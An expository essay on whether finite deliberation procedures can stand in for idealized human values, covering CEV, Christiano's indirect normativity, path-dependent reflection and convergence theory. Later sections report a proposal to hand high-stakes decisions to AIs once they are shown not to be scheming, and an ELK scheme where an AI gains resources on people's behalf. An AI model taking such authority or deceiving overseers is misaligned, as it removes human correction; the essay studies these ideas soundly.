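# Finite deliberation as a stand-in for idealized human values

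## Idealized reflection and the procedures that stand in for it

Some philosophers hold that what a person really values is whatever that person would want after learning every relevant fact and thinking without a time limit. A few AI researchers have proposed giving an AI the same sort of target for humanity as a whole. The hypothetical process of learning and thinking is an *idealization procedure*. Nobody can carry one out, so people use *finite procedures*, which do end, such as a weekend of discussion among randomly chosen citizens or a staged argument between two AI systems in front of a human judge. A finite procedure becomes a *proxy* once someone uses its answer in place of the idealized one.

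At an event in London in January 2010, a sample of the British public said, before and after deliberating, whether sixteen-year-olds should have the vote. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* reports that support for lowering the voting age to 16 rose from 40% to 51%. Support might be 80%, or 25%, if these same people could read every study of teenage voters, hear every argument and every reply to it, and go on thinking until they had nothing left to consider. Nobody knows that figure, because no event could allow for so much deliberation.

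### The full-consideration attitude

Political scientists who study events of this kind have a notation for that third answer. Write A for a person's attitude to a policy, on a scale from 0 (wholly against) to 1 (wholly for), with 0.5 as neutral. Write A* for the attitude the same person would hold with unlimited information and unlimited reflection. They call A* the *full-consideration attitude*, and they take it as an axiom that A* is the attitude most in line with the person's own values and interests. Each person has their own A*, and nothing in the definition makes any two of them equal. How appropriate a present attitude is, for the person who holds it, then depends on how close it lies to A*:

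appropriateness = 1 − |A − A*|

The measure is 1 when the two attitudes match, and 0 when someone holds one extreme attitude but would hold the opposite one on full consideration.

Suppose a participant in London arrived at 0.4 and left at 0.6. If her A* is 0.9, the weekend raised the appropriateness of her attitude from 0.5 to 0.7. If her A* is 0.2, the weekend lowered it from 0.8 to 0.6. To tell whether the weekend helped her, an observer would only need to know whether A* is above or below 0.5, the midpoint between her two answers. Her questionnaires don't show this, because her answers are the same in both cases.

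The political scientists who defined the measure concede that we never know A* and that even estimating it can be tricky. They ask the reader only to suppose that it exists. Others have tried to estimate something like it statistically, by predicting how ill-informed voters would vote if they knew as much as better-informed voters who otherwise resemble them. These estimates may account for some of the missing information, but they can't show how people would vote after unlimited reflection, because the better-informed voters haven't reflected without limit either.

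### Two versions of the ideal for an AI

The best-known attempt to turn idealized reflection into a goal for a machine is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) introduces the idea with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him the box he asked for would not help him. Fred's *decision* is to take box A, but in a plain sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this his *volition*.

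CEV extends this to everybody. The AI is to act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to who they wish to be, and had spent longer growing up together. The example of Fred and the boxes illustrates knowing more. Thinking faster matters when another week's thought would predictably reveal a better way to get what one wants. The third condition deals with conflict within a person. Fred plans to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others, but his real motive is hatred, which he sincerely believes is never a reason to kill. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified at the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. The last condition is included because people form their views in company, and someone who developed alone in a padded cell would become a different person.

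The word *coherent* means that the AI acts only where people's extrapolated wishes agree strongly enough. Agreement depends on how strong and clear the wishes are as well as how many people share them, so a strong and clear preference in 10% of humanity might counter a weak and confused one in 60%. Yudkowsky names three things that make an extrapolation less trustworthy. *Spread* is unpredictability, where a person's volition could go several ways. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone would reject a banana if given one and complain if not. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as they are now. At a short distance, the person would readily agree once they heard the explanation. At a medium distance, they would first need long education and argument, and at a long distance, they would find the result incomprehensible. On this scale, a weekend with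 briefing papers covers a short distance and perhaps the start of a medium one.

A later version, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, extrapolates an individual in only three directions, which are knowing more, considering more arguments, and knowing oneself better (with, to some degree, more self-control). According to the page, if nearly everyone would still object to being killed after extrapolation but people would still disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should prevent the killing and leave the pizza alone. If nothing coheres, the designers have probably picked a silly way of extrapolating and should think again. But the page acknowledges that designers who try a dozen definitions until one passes will probably end up with the first one whose remaining faults they can't see.

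CEV is a description of a goal in prose. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, set out to state one precisely. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a procedure that would work out the right goal, in place of the goal itself. The construction goes roughly like this:

1. Define one particular human being mathematically, for instance as the simplest model that fits a record of what the person perceived and did.
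2. Place that simulated person in a virtual environment with very powerful computers and an enormous amount of time.
3. Let the person deliberate, by whatever methods they choose, and at the end enter a utility function (a rule that assigns a value to each possible outcome) at a virtual terminal.
4. Give the AI the goal of maximizing whatever that utility function turns out to be.

The AI has to reason about what the simulation would output, but it need not run the simulation, much as one can reason about the result of a long calculation without finishing it. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* defines the utility U(w) of a possible world w as how good a person would judge w to be after an idealized process of reflection. The AI then looks for the action with the highest expected U.

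Christiano claimed only that this was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without caveats. He did not think it solved the problem of controlling an AI. *Extrapolating values without outsourcing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the formalization for leaving the extrapolation to the simulated people. It sketches an alternative in which researchers identify the human decision procedure themselves, idealize it by its own standards and give the AI the result. The post describes Christiano's construction accurately, but he might well accept the criticism, since the purpose was to hand the philosophy to someone with more time. The risk lies in that delegation, because the definition is only as good as the simulated people's deliberation, and every doubt about whether long deliberation goes well also applies to the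 formalization.

### Why nobody can run either one

The most obvious obstacle is the length of the run. Christiano's definition picks out a definite answer, just as an extremely distant digit of pi is definite, but nobody will ever compute either by brute force. An AI with this goal would be guessing the output of a program it could never run. Its guesses might be excellent, but no one could check them against the actual output.

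Simulating a person also requires a formal specification of that person, and none exists. Current neuroscience is far from sufficient for writing one. A machine could try to infer one from observed behaviour, but a model that fits the observations may still go wrong in a situation as strange as a million years at a virtual terminal. Yudkowsky says that no amount of computing power would make a perfect simulation of a person possible, partly because of quantum randomness. A simulation detailed enough to be accurate might also be conscious and have the moral claims of a person. Forbidding conscious simulations would limit accuracy for individuals, and Yudkowsky worries that it might also introduce systematic biases. His fallback is to predict the aggregate. An AI might be 99% confident that a perfect extrapolation would show between 78% and 82% of humanity agreeing to some proposition, without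 being able to predict much about any individual. That might be enough for emergencies, although the AI would still be estimating an extrapolation that no one has observed.

More computing power and better neuroscience would ease those two difficulties but not the third, which is that somebody has to choose the conditions of reflection. These include whether the simulated person has company, which books are available, who answers questions, whether the person may alter their own mind, and who decides when they have finished. For CEV, somebody must also choose whose volitions to include. The definition on the Arbital page covers all living humans but leaves out other mammals and the dead, partly because this is an obvious group for people to agree on. A commenter on the page objected that one could make a case for several other groups, such as everyone who has ever lived, or people weighted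 by their present influence. Yudkowsky grants that different reasonable starting definitions might lead to different endpoints, each best by its own standards. Whether reflection has a single endpoint is a separate dispute, but if the endpoint depends on the conditions, a definition of A* that leaves them open does not define a single attitude.

### Five finite procedures

The procedures people can actually run are much more modest than idealized reflection. In a *deliberative poll*, organizers survey a random sample of the public, send the participants balanced briefing materials, and bring them together for a weekend to talk in small moderated groups and question competing experts. The organizers then ask the original survey questions again. James Fishkin devised the method in 1988, and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab counts more than 150 such polls in over 50 countries and jurisdictions.

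A *citizens' assembly* also draws its members by lottery. Like the deliberative poll, it is a *mini-public*, a small group of citizens standing in for a large one. It usually meets over several weekends. Its members write recommendations and vote on them together, whereas participants in a deliberative poll answer questionnaires privately and don't have to reach a joint decision.

An *AI mediator* is a language model that reads group members' opinions on an issue and drafts statements meant to win the group's endorsement. The members rate or criticize the drafts, and the model writes new ones in response. The result is a text that many of them can accept, though it may not be what any of them would have written.

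In *amplification*, a person with a question too large to answer alone splits it into smaller questions, passes these to copies of themselves or to AI assistants, and combines the answers. The helpers can split their questions in turn, forming a tree. Amplification only approximates its own ideal, called HCH, in which this tree grows without bound.

In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do, and the judge picks a winner. The hope is that a false claim is easier to expose than to defend, so that a weak judge can reach a verdict they could not have reached alone.

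### What a proxy is supposed to do

Supporters of these procedures make different claims for them, often without saying which.

The most ambitious claim is that the procedure *estimates the ideal answer*. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab comes close to this when it says that the changes in a deliberative poll "represent the conclusions the public would reach" if people could become more informed and engaged. The lab's *America in One Room* is similarly about finding out what Americans "would really think" of reforms to their democracy if they could weigh the options under good conditions. Both claims fall short of A*, because a few days under good conditions are far less than unlimited reflection. The lab's random sampling supports the inference that if everyone had spent such a weekend, public opinion would have moved in about the same way. It does not support the further inference,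 needed to reach A*, from a weekend of deliberation to the limit of reflection.

A weaker claim is that the procedure is *the first stretch of the ideal process*. On this claim, the answer on Sunday evening need not be near A*. Someone who hears the whole case for votes at sixteen on Saturday and the whole case against on Sunday may be further from A* on Saturday night than on Friday, and still be reflecting as they should. But the early stretch must leave people able to continue the process. CEV is meant to work this way. Yudkowsky wants it as a starting procedure, good enough for finding out what procedure people would like next, and he insists that such a procedure should not begin by taking irreversible steps. A deliberation that made its participants resistant to further argument would fail by this standard even if its answer happened to be right.

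Another view is that the procedure *replaces the ideal*, so the assembly is not trying to match a hidden answer. Its members were drawn fairly, heard the competing cases and made up their minds, and no public decision can have better authority than that. Yudkowsky says something similar about dealings between ordinary people. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the matter is settled, because humans are bad at extrapolating one another and too fond of running other people's lives. On this view, evidence about distance from A* is irrelevant. Objections about who turned up, who wrote the briefing and who did most of the talking become much more serious, because the decision's authority now depends entirely on the fairness of the procedure.

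An organizer may claim that an assembly shows what the public would think on reflection, then answer only that the process was fair when a critic asks how anyone knows. Both claims may be defensible, but they need different evidence.

### Settling, agreement and accuracy

Anyone who does want to estimate A* can observe settling and agreement, but neither is the same as accuracy. *Settling* means that the successive answers of one procedure change less and less. *Agreement* means that different participants, or different runs of a procedure, arrive at the same answer. *Accuracy* is closeness to the full-consideration attitude, if there is one.

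A participant's view can settle even as it moves away from her A*. Suppose the participant from London gives her view after each of five sessions as 0.40, 0.52, 0.58, 0.61 and 0.62, so that the changes shrink from 0.12 to 0.01. Suppose also that the briefing left out some research on how sixteen-year-olds actually vote, that she would have found it decisive, and that her A* is 0.3. The appropriateness of her attitude then fell from 0.9 to 0.68 over the five sessions, and her answers settled because she had used up the material she was given. A second weekend with new participants and the same briefing would repeat the omission, and its result might closely match the first. An error of this kind, common to every run, is a *shared bias*, which cannot be detected by repeating the procedure.

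Reaching agreement can make people's attitudes less appropriate. Suppose two people would disagree on full consideration, with A*s of 0.8 and 0.2, because one cares most about the independence of the young and the other about their immaturity. They arrive at 0.7 and 0.3, get on well, and leave agreeing at 0.5. The organizers see consensus, but each participant's appropriateness has fallen from 0.9 to 0.7 because both have moved away from what they would think on full consideration.

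Fred's diamond is an easier case because anyone can open box B and look. An experimenter who already knows where the diamond is can therefore test whether a procedure leads people to it. This is a *known-answer test*, and it directly measures accuracy on questions whose answers someone can look up. Nobody can look up the right voting age. A procedure that reliably finds the diamond might also do well on the voting age, but expecting it to do so assumes that people make the same errors about what they want as they do about facts.

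## Arguments over whether reflection has a single endpoint

Measuring how close an attitude is to A* only makes sense if each person has a single A*. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in 2021 that people may not. He was criticizing a view he had leaned towards himself, which he calls idealizing subjectivism. It holds that a thing is valuable for a person if, and because, that person would care about it after some idealization procedure. On this view, the procedure's result makes the thing valuable rather than revealing a value it already had, so nobody can reject a procedure on the ground that it gives the wrong answer.

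Carlsmith compares people with an imaginary robot whose programmers wrote "maximize paperclips" into a slot in its code. Engineers could make this robot smarter and then read the slot to check that its values were unchanged. People have a tangle of desires, habits and half-held principles instead of such a slot, and idealization is supposed to make these coherent. If a person's values are defined as whatever this procedure produces, nobody can require the procedure to leave them unchanged.

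This makes it hard to tell insight from brainwashing. Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns altruists into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist who hears about the novel can't tell whether it would corrupt her or show her a better way to live, but after reading it she would be sure it had shown her a better way. Being suspicious of any method of persuasion that would work equally well with any message doesn't reliably separate the two. The novel works because of its content, so it would escape this suspicion. People's attachment to whichever home town they were raised in would not, though few would call it brainwashing.

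### Two orders of argument

A hypothetical case shows how the order of reflection could decide where it ends. Denise has $10,000, which she can spend on a grand piano, give to a malaria charity, or divide between the two. The share she thinks she should give, x, starts at 0.5. She has two things to read, an essay arguing that letting a distant child die is as bad as walking past a child drowning in a pond, and a pianist's memoir that makes a life devoted to music look like the best life there is.

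Suppose that each text moves her towards its conclusion by a fraction of the remaining distance, and that this fraction equals her current sympathy with that conclusion. The essay then moves her from x to x + x(1 − x), and the memoir moves her to x − x(1 − x).

If she reads the essay first, she goes up to 0.75, and the memoir then brings her down to 0.56. If she reads the memoir first, she goes down to 0.25, and the essay brings her back up to 0.44. If she keeps rereading both texts in the same order, her views develop like this:

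| Times she has read both | Share to charity, essay first | Share to charity, memoir first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

One sequence settles on giving everything and the other on giving nothing, though she reads the same texts equally often in both. Choosing each text by coin toss wouldn't solve the problem. The two texts always move her by equal amounts in opposite directions, so her view would stay at 0.5 on average, but any single run would still end at one of the extremes, with an even chance of each.

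Each Denise would defend the order in which she read the texts. The donor thinks people should understand what the children need before a charming memoir gives them an excuse to look away. The pianist thinks people should find out what they love before an essayist makes them feel guilty about it. Each thinks the other lost her way. Their endorsements can't show which of them is right, because either woman would have said the opposite if she had read the texts in the other order.

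Denise may have no single A* to discover, unlike the London participant, whose A* was just unknown to the observer. Averaging Denise's two endpoints gives 0.5, a view that both of her later selves reject.

Real people may not respond to arguments as Denise does, and this rule was chosen to make the order matter. But much smaller accidents might have a similar effect. An early commenter on Yudkowsky's writing about ethics pointed out that someone's mood when they hear an argument could influence whether they come to trust it.

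### Who chooses the procedure

One response is to find a reason to privilege one procedure over the rest. Carlsmith considers whether the right procedure is simply the one that gives a person full information. Information does correct some mistakes. A man who wants his puppy to be happy would stop wanting that if he learned it was an unconscious robot. But Denise could know everything about malaria and pianos and still be torn between them. Carlsmith sees no reason to think that complete knowledge could settle what she should want for its own sake if incomplete knowledge can't.

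A fully informed version of a person might also be unrecognizable to them. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the universe with tiny mirrored machines but can't explain their appeal to his present self. This other self insists that choosing a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake, and Carlsmith can't tell whether it has seen something precious or gone badly wrong.

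A person's present attitudes may not settle which reflection procedure to use, because people are often as torn about how to reflect as about what to value. Letting those attitudes decide also treats people as infallible about procedure, when some would happily choose one that closed off further evidence early and left them permanently deceived.

Using the procedure a person would choose after idealization is circular, because idealizing the person already requires a procedure. Requiring that a procedure endorse itself doesn't help much, since someone brainwashed into loving paperclips would probably approve of the brainwashing. Adding more checks leads to a regress. If ten copies of a person are to think for a thousand years, with ten more copies checking every step, it is hard to say why there shouldn't be a hundred copies and a billion years.

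Carlsmith allows that different reflection procedures might converge. Even if they don't, he thinks hardly any plausible version of himself would end up wanting to eat bricks or torture cats. A finite procedure can therefore still be a proxy for the values that nearly all of these possible selves would share. Where they disagree, he thinks people have to choose which of them to listen to, and that this choice partly creates their values. The result of a weekend of deliberation would then be one piece of advice among many, which a person could reasonably ignore.

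Some people might prefer to bet that all good procedures lead to the same place, and defer to one of them. If they are right, they get the right answer. The bet is sensible for someone whose values are still unformed, since they seem to lose nothing if the procedures disagree. But someone with firm convictions might give up a cause they would have fought for because of an arbitrary result.

### Advisers who know everything

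Philosophers had doubts about fully informed advisers long before this. John Stuart Mill proposed that the better of two pleasures is the one that people who know both prefer. Later writers, including Henry Sidgwick and Richard Brandt, developed this idea into the view that a person's good depends on what they would want with full information. Between 1988 and 1995, several critics argued that nobody could have the information required. David Velleman objected that people respond differently to the same facts depending on how they are presented, so knowing all the facts doesn't determine a single response. Connie Rosati argued that an adviser who could appreciate every possible life from the inside might need a personality so different from the original person's that the advice would lose its authority.

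In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) recalls his earlier example of a fully informed adviser who would need to know what each of a person's possible first kisses would be like. After the first few, the adviser could no longer experience a kiss as someone who had never kissed anybody. Erasing the adviser's memory between kisses would solve this, but then the adviser couldn't compare them. The problem is worst for choices between whole ways of life, and less serious for a question like the voting age, which a person can probably judge without having lived every possible life.

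David Enoch asked in 2005 why anyone who thinks that desires determine value should idealize those desires at all. People who want to know the time have a good reason to keep their watch's battery charged, because there is a correct time and a working watch is more likely to show it. If the time simply were whatever the watch showed, they would have no reason to charge the battery. Enoch thinks the same reasoning applies to idealized desires. Better conditions of reflection make sense if desires track values that exist independently of them, but then desires don't determine value. If desires do determine value, he sees no good reason to prefer idealized desires to actual ones, except that relying on actual desires leads to answers nobody wants to defend. He allows that someone who openly sets out to revise the ordinary concept of value has a better case.

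Sobel replies that the point of idealizing is to give a person an accurate forecast. Someone who longs to marry a high-school sweetheart, not realizing they are incompatible, wants the marriage she imagines and not, in the relevant sense, the one she would get. More information makes her desire more truly a desire for its object, and this requires no independent fact about which marriage is good. Sobel compares this to an ice cream test in which the testers cleanse the taster's palate and vary the order of the flavours, so that each taste gives a fair impression of what eating that flavour is like. They can do this without knowing which flavour the taster ought to prefer.

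This answers Enoch on information and experience, and it gives a deliberative poll a definite task, since good briefing materials help participants base what they want on what a policy would actually be like. But it doesn't justify other kinds of idealization, such as making people calmer or more consistent, or giving them another thousand years. The ice cream test also assumes that a clean palate exists. Denise doesn't have one, because whichever text she reads first changes how she takes the other, and nobody can say which reading is undistorted.

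If Enoch is right that good idealization tracks independent values, a single A* is not needed. A finite procedure would be an instrument for tracking those values, as a watch tracks the time, and two people who reflected their way to opposite conclusions could be wrong by different amounts. However, nobody has an independent measure of those values to check the procedure against.

### Small steps

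Christiano agreed with Carlsmith that "what an idealized version of me would judge good" doesn't work as a definition of the good, but defended it as a heuristic. He argued that people who are busy averting catastrophes or competing with one another are badly placed to work out what matters. They can often imagine a modestly better situation, such as one without the risk of extinction, and trust the people in it to decide how to improve it further. To address the problem that self-endorsement is too easy to achieve, Christiano proposed taking small steps, with the people at each step approving the next, so that nobody has to judge a mind much different from their own, such as a galaxy-sized one.

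Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), turn this into a way of giving an AI a goal. They assume that researchers have already found a way to get honest answers from the AI to questions that people can understand. The procedure then goes like this:

1. The AI considers many possible futures. A person today, call them H0, asks it about the people in those futures and picks the one they would most like to delegate to. This is H1, who will often be the same person tomorrow, fed and unharmed.
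2. H1 picks H2 in the same way. H1 doesn't exist yet, so the AI has to predict the choice.
3. The choosing continues through H3, H4 and so on for a very long time.
4. The AI takes the action that the last delegate would like best.

H0 judges only what happens over the next day or so and leaves questions about the distant future to delegates who understand them better. The AI needn't predict those delegates' opinions in any detail. For now, it has to keep people safe, gain resources and influence on their behalf, and wait until they have worked out what they want. The proposal also assumes that the people involved are basically reasonable and that keeping them safe is relatively easy.

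Christiano, Cotra and Xu acknowledge that small errors at each step could make the chain go badly wrong, and that it isn't at all clear whether it leads somewhere good. They consider the risk essentially unavoidable, because people already make daily choices that affect who they will be tomorrow, and any hope of eventually reaching good conclusions depends on the same sort of chain.

The chain can end with someone H0 would reject, even if every delegate approves of the next. Suppose each delegate approves of anyone whose view is within 0.02 of their own. If H0 is at 0.50 and picks H1 at 0.52, who picks H2 at 0.54, and so on, then H25 is at 1.00. Errors do much more damage if they share a direction. A hundred errors of 0.005 in random directions would typically add up to about 0.05, while a hundred in the same direction add up to 0.5.

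H0 could demand a veto over every later delegate. That would limit the drift, but it would also prevent the delegates from learning anything that H0 couldn't yet understand. Neither approval at every step nor rejection by H0 shows whether the endpoint is right. Most people at fifteen would reject some of what they believe at fifty, and in many cases the fifty-year-old is right.

Someone might also deliberately push the chain in a particular direction. Christiano, Cotra and Xu imagine a ten-second advertisement, designed by a brilliant marketer, that leads a person to conclude five years later that paperclips are wonderful. To that person, nothing in those five years of thought looks wrong. As a defence, they propose considering all the other advertisements the person could have watched and would have been equally happy to watch. If nearly all the resulting versions of the person think little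 of paperclips, the AI should distrust the exception. This averaging wouldn't help Denise, because her possible selves divide evenly. It could also backfire. If most mixtures of air slowly drove people mad, normal air would be the exception when averaging over mixtures, so Christiano, Cotra and Xu add a presumption in favour of conditions that people are adapted to.

Christiano concedes that the simple heuristic soon loses its value, after the first few steps have fixed the most obvious problems. People then face hard questions about which idealizations are best, and eventually about what is good. Even the early steps involve value judgements. In a group, an early improvement can change who has power over later ones, and Christiano thinks something similar may happen among one person's conflicting desires.

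Stepwise ratification therefore supports treating a finite procedure as the first stretch of a longer process, but not as an estimate of A*.

### Reflection that goes wrong

Deliberating in small steps still depends on how well people deliberate. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often writes about AI and philosophy, worries that people frequently go badly wrong when they deliberate, whether alone or in groups. Someone alone has nobody to point out mistakes. A group can correct them, but it also brings rivalry, and people adopt moral views partly to gain status or to stay in good standing with their friends. People could decide in advance which influences may change their views and exclude the rest, but social influence is a large part of how anyone's views develop. It is also hard to tell honest argument from a bid for power, particularly once the person arguing has an AI to help.

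If Wei Dai is right, a weekend of deliberation might be a better proxy for idealized values than a century of it, because stopping early limits the time in which deliberation can go wrong. The unlimited reflection in the definition of A* may then be a risk. Dai's worry alone doesn't settle how often deliberation goes wrong or whether length makes it worse, which are empirical questions.

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, similarly worries that the simulated people in Christiano's 2012 formalization might become twisted in their ideal environment in ways that nobody can yet predict, or that the social pressures among them might turn bad. He argues that since people outside the process can already describe such failures, its output can't define human values. Others replied that the people inside could anticipate the same failures and quarantine part of their society to study it. Armstrong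 doesn't trust them to think of every problem he has thought of, or to do so before altering themselves. Including many more people would bring in more ideas, but also more opportunities for the group to go wrong. He would prefer people to settle as much as possible about values now, while they still understand the pressures they are under, and leave the technical problems to their simulated successors.

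A more optimistic view is that AIs could do the reflecting. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026), a guest essay for the research organization Forethought, argues that humanity should eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that change their values in response to moral argument. The pseudonymous author thinks such AIs could be wiser and more virtuous than people, and that human values will drift over the centuries anyway unless somebody locks them in. The author would delay the handover until there is strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming and have stable preferences, and until they have done well on lower-stakes work, such as running a company. The AIs would also have to be good at philosophy, which professional philosophers could help judge.

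Bentham's Bulldog rejects handing over to an AI after "arbitrary reflection" as potentially disastrous. The essay proposes that the AIs first work out whether objective moral truths exist and, if so, follow them. If not, they should act on a compromise among the views people would reach on ideal reflection. In the essay's example, half of humanity would want the greatest total welfare, 30% would hold a view centred on the interests of particular people, and 20% would count an extra life as good only above some level of welfare. The AIs would then decide as a parliament with seats in those proportions.

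The proposed tests could expose an incompetent or deceptive AI, and they are more than most advocates of long reflection offer. But Carlsmith's problem also applies to the compromise. If the views people reach depend on the order in which they hear the arguments, there is no fact about whether the first group should have 50% of the seats or 30%. An AI would have to choose the conditions of reflection before it could work out each group's share, and running a company well is not evidence that it would choose those conditions well.

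### Fair deliberation without a hidden answer

Some political philosophers, called *proceduralists*, would say that the search for an endpoint is misguided. They hold that fair deliberation replaces the ideal instead of estimating it. On this view, it makes no sense to ask how far a citizens' assembly fell short of A*, just as it makes no sense to ask whether a fair lottery picked the right winner.

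Fabienne Peter has defended perhaps the purest version of this position. In her account, democratic legitimacy depends on people deliberating as equals and giving one another's contributions a fair hearing, and there is no standard of correctness outside the process. The assembly is therefore not a proxy for anything. Path dependence is also much less troubling, because if two fair assemblies heard the same arguments in different orders and reached opposite decisions, both decisions would be legitimate.

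Jürgen Habermas keeps an ideal of how people should discuss norms. He holds that a norm is valid if everyone it affects could agree to it in a rational discourse, where nobody is excluded and people are swayed only by the better argument. Real discussions fall short of this, and he treats a majority vote as a pause in an argument that the losing side can reopen. On his view, a finite procedure can therefore approximate the ideal discussion. An observer would judge how close it came by checking who was excluded and who was afraid to speak, without estimating the answer that unlimited discussion would produce.

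David Estlund thinks that fairness is not enough. Tossing a coin is fair, yet few people would want to govern a country that way, which suggests that they expect deliberation to do better than chance. His position, *epistemic proceduralism*, resembles the common view that a jury's verdict has authority even when it is mistaken, because trials tend to get things right and people can accept them as a way of deciding.

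Bentham's Bulldog would ask why people should settle for that if an AI could do better. Nobody thinks doctors need democratic input from people who know nothing about cancer before deciding which treatments to develop, and the essay suggests that the quality of political decisions may likewise matter more than who makes them. Estlund argues that knowing better doesn't by itself give anyone the right to rule. Experts' authority would need a justification that all reasonable points of view could accept, and people reasonably disagree about who the moral experts are. Estlund still requires evidence that a procedure's decisions are accurate in general, but an assembly can be wrong about the voting age without losing its authority.

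## How convergence could be detected from finite runs

In an online discussion of his 2012 formalization, Christiano wrote that reflection should continue long enough "that we expect it to have converged adequately". He thought this required only an ability to predict what would happen as people reflected, not a theory of how their minds work. But nobody can watch the whole process, so the prediction has to rest on a finite record, such as the five answers the London participant gave over her weekend. Anyone relying on such a record needs to know whether the answers have stopped changing for good and whether the final answer is right.

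### Right eventually, but nobody can tell when

In 1965, E. Mark Gold and Hilary Putnam published papers in the same issue of a logic journal on what a computer can compute if it is allowed to change its answer. *Limiting recursion* (Gold, 1965) defines a procedure as solving a problem in the limit if it produces an endless sequence of guesses that, after some finite point, are all the same correct answer.

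An example is the question of whether a given computer program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no ordinary procedure can answer this correctly for every program. A procedure that may revise its answer can do it. It runs the program, answers "no" for as long as the program keeps going, and switches to "yes" if the program stops. For each program, it changes its answer at most once and ends up right. But someone who has seen a million noes in a row can't tell whether the program will run forever or stop at the next step.

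No general rule could identify the final answer, because anyone who had one could solve Turing's problem by waiting until the rule applied and then reading off the answer. Putnam (1965), in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, points out that someone who always trusts the latest answer will make only finitely many mistakes, but will never be sure of having the correct one. He also considers procedures with a known cap on the number of changes. The cap shows that an answer is final only once the procedure has used all its changes. In the example, the procedure can change its answer only once, from "no" to "yes", so only a "yes" can be recognized as final.

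This model of reflection is optimistic because it assumes the process reaches the right answer. Even under that assumption, a person whose view had stayed the same for ten years would have no general way of knowing it was final.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a reasoner with the same difficulty, an algorithm that gives every statement in a mathematical language a probability and revises it daily. The paper treats each probability as the price of a share that pays a dollar if the statement is true. The algorithm sets these prices so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits at limited risk. Every probability therefore approaches a limit, because if a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents forever, a trader could make unlimited profits by buying low and selling high.

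If a statement has a proof, the reasoner's probability for it converges to 1. But Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that no computable formula can give, for every provable statement and every margin of error, a day after which the probability stays within that margin of 1. A computer with such a formula could decide whether any statement was provable by searching for a proof while also looking for a day after the deadline on which the probability was still too low. One of the searches would always succeed, but logicians have shown that no computer can decide provability in general. If the axioms neither prove nor refute a statement, its probability converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1, so the reasoner settles without reaching a verdict.

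Statisticians face a more practical version of the problem. They often draw samples with a Markov chain, a process that moves at random between states, with each move depending only on the current state. After enough moves, the starting state hardly matters. To judge whether a chain has run for long enough, statisticians may start several copies in different states and compare the results, much as someone might compare several assemblies. Bhatnagar, Bogdanov and Mossel (2010), in *The Computational Complexity of Estimating Convergence Time*, prove that no efficient test can do this reliably for every chain, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard for computers. The result holds even if the tester knows the chain's exact rule, its starting state and a correct upper limit on the time it needs. It also holds if the test only has to distinguish a chain that is close to its long-run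 distribution by some time from one that is still far from it at a multiple of that time.

The theorem is about worst-case chains, and diagnostics may work well on ordinary ones. But the organizer of an assembly is in a weaker position than the statistician, because nobody has written down the rule by which people change their minds.

### What an assumption about shrinking steps buys

With a strong enough assumption, an observer can say how far there is left to go. Suppose that every round of deliberation follows the same rule, and that this rule brings any two views closer together. The gap between them after a round is at most q times the gap before it, for some fixed q below 1. Mathematicians call such a rule a *contraction*. A theorem of Stefan Banach guarantees that a contraction has exactly one resting point and that repeated rounds lead there from any starting view. NTNU's *Banach's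 Fixed Point Theorem and Applications*, lecture notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, derives a bound on the distance that remains:

remaining distance ≤ q/(1 − q) × last change

The bound holds because each change is at most q times the one before. If the last change was d, the later changes add up to at most qd + q²d + q³d + …, which is qd/(1 − q).

If an assembly's average view starts at 0.30 and rises by 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05 over three rounds, it ends the third round at 0.65. If q is 0.5, the remaining distance is at most 0.5/0.5 × 0.05 = 0.05, so the endpoint lies between 0.60 and 0.70. After the first round, the organizers can already use a related formula in the notes, which needs only q and the first change, to work out that six rounds will bring the average within 0.01 of the endpoint.

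The answer depends heavily on q. If q is 0.8, the remaining distance could be as much as 0.20, and if q is 0.9, it could be 0.45, which leaves most of the scale open. The halving changes don't establish that q is 0.5, because q has to cover every pair of views and every later round, including those that nobody has observed. Two quite different processes could begin in the same way:

| Round | Changes keep halving | Someone raises a new argument in round 5 |
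|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.675 | 0.675 |
| 5 | 0.688 | 0.56 |
| 6 | 0.694 | 0.43 |
| 7 | 0.697 | 0.48 |

After round 4, an organizer who assumed q was 0.5 would estimate an endpoint between 0.65 and 0.70 in both cases, but at round 6 the second assembly is at 0.43.

Shrinking changes don't guarantee an endpoint. Changes of 1/10, 1/11, 1/12 and so on shrink toward zero, but their sum grows without limit. A view that changed by these amounts could move back and forth between 0 and 1 forever, with each crossing taking nearly three times as many rounds as the one before.

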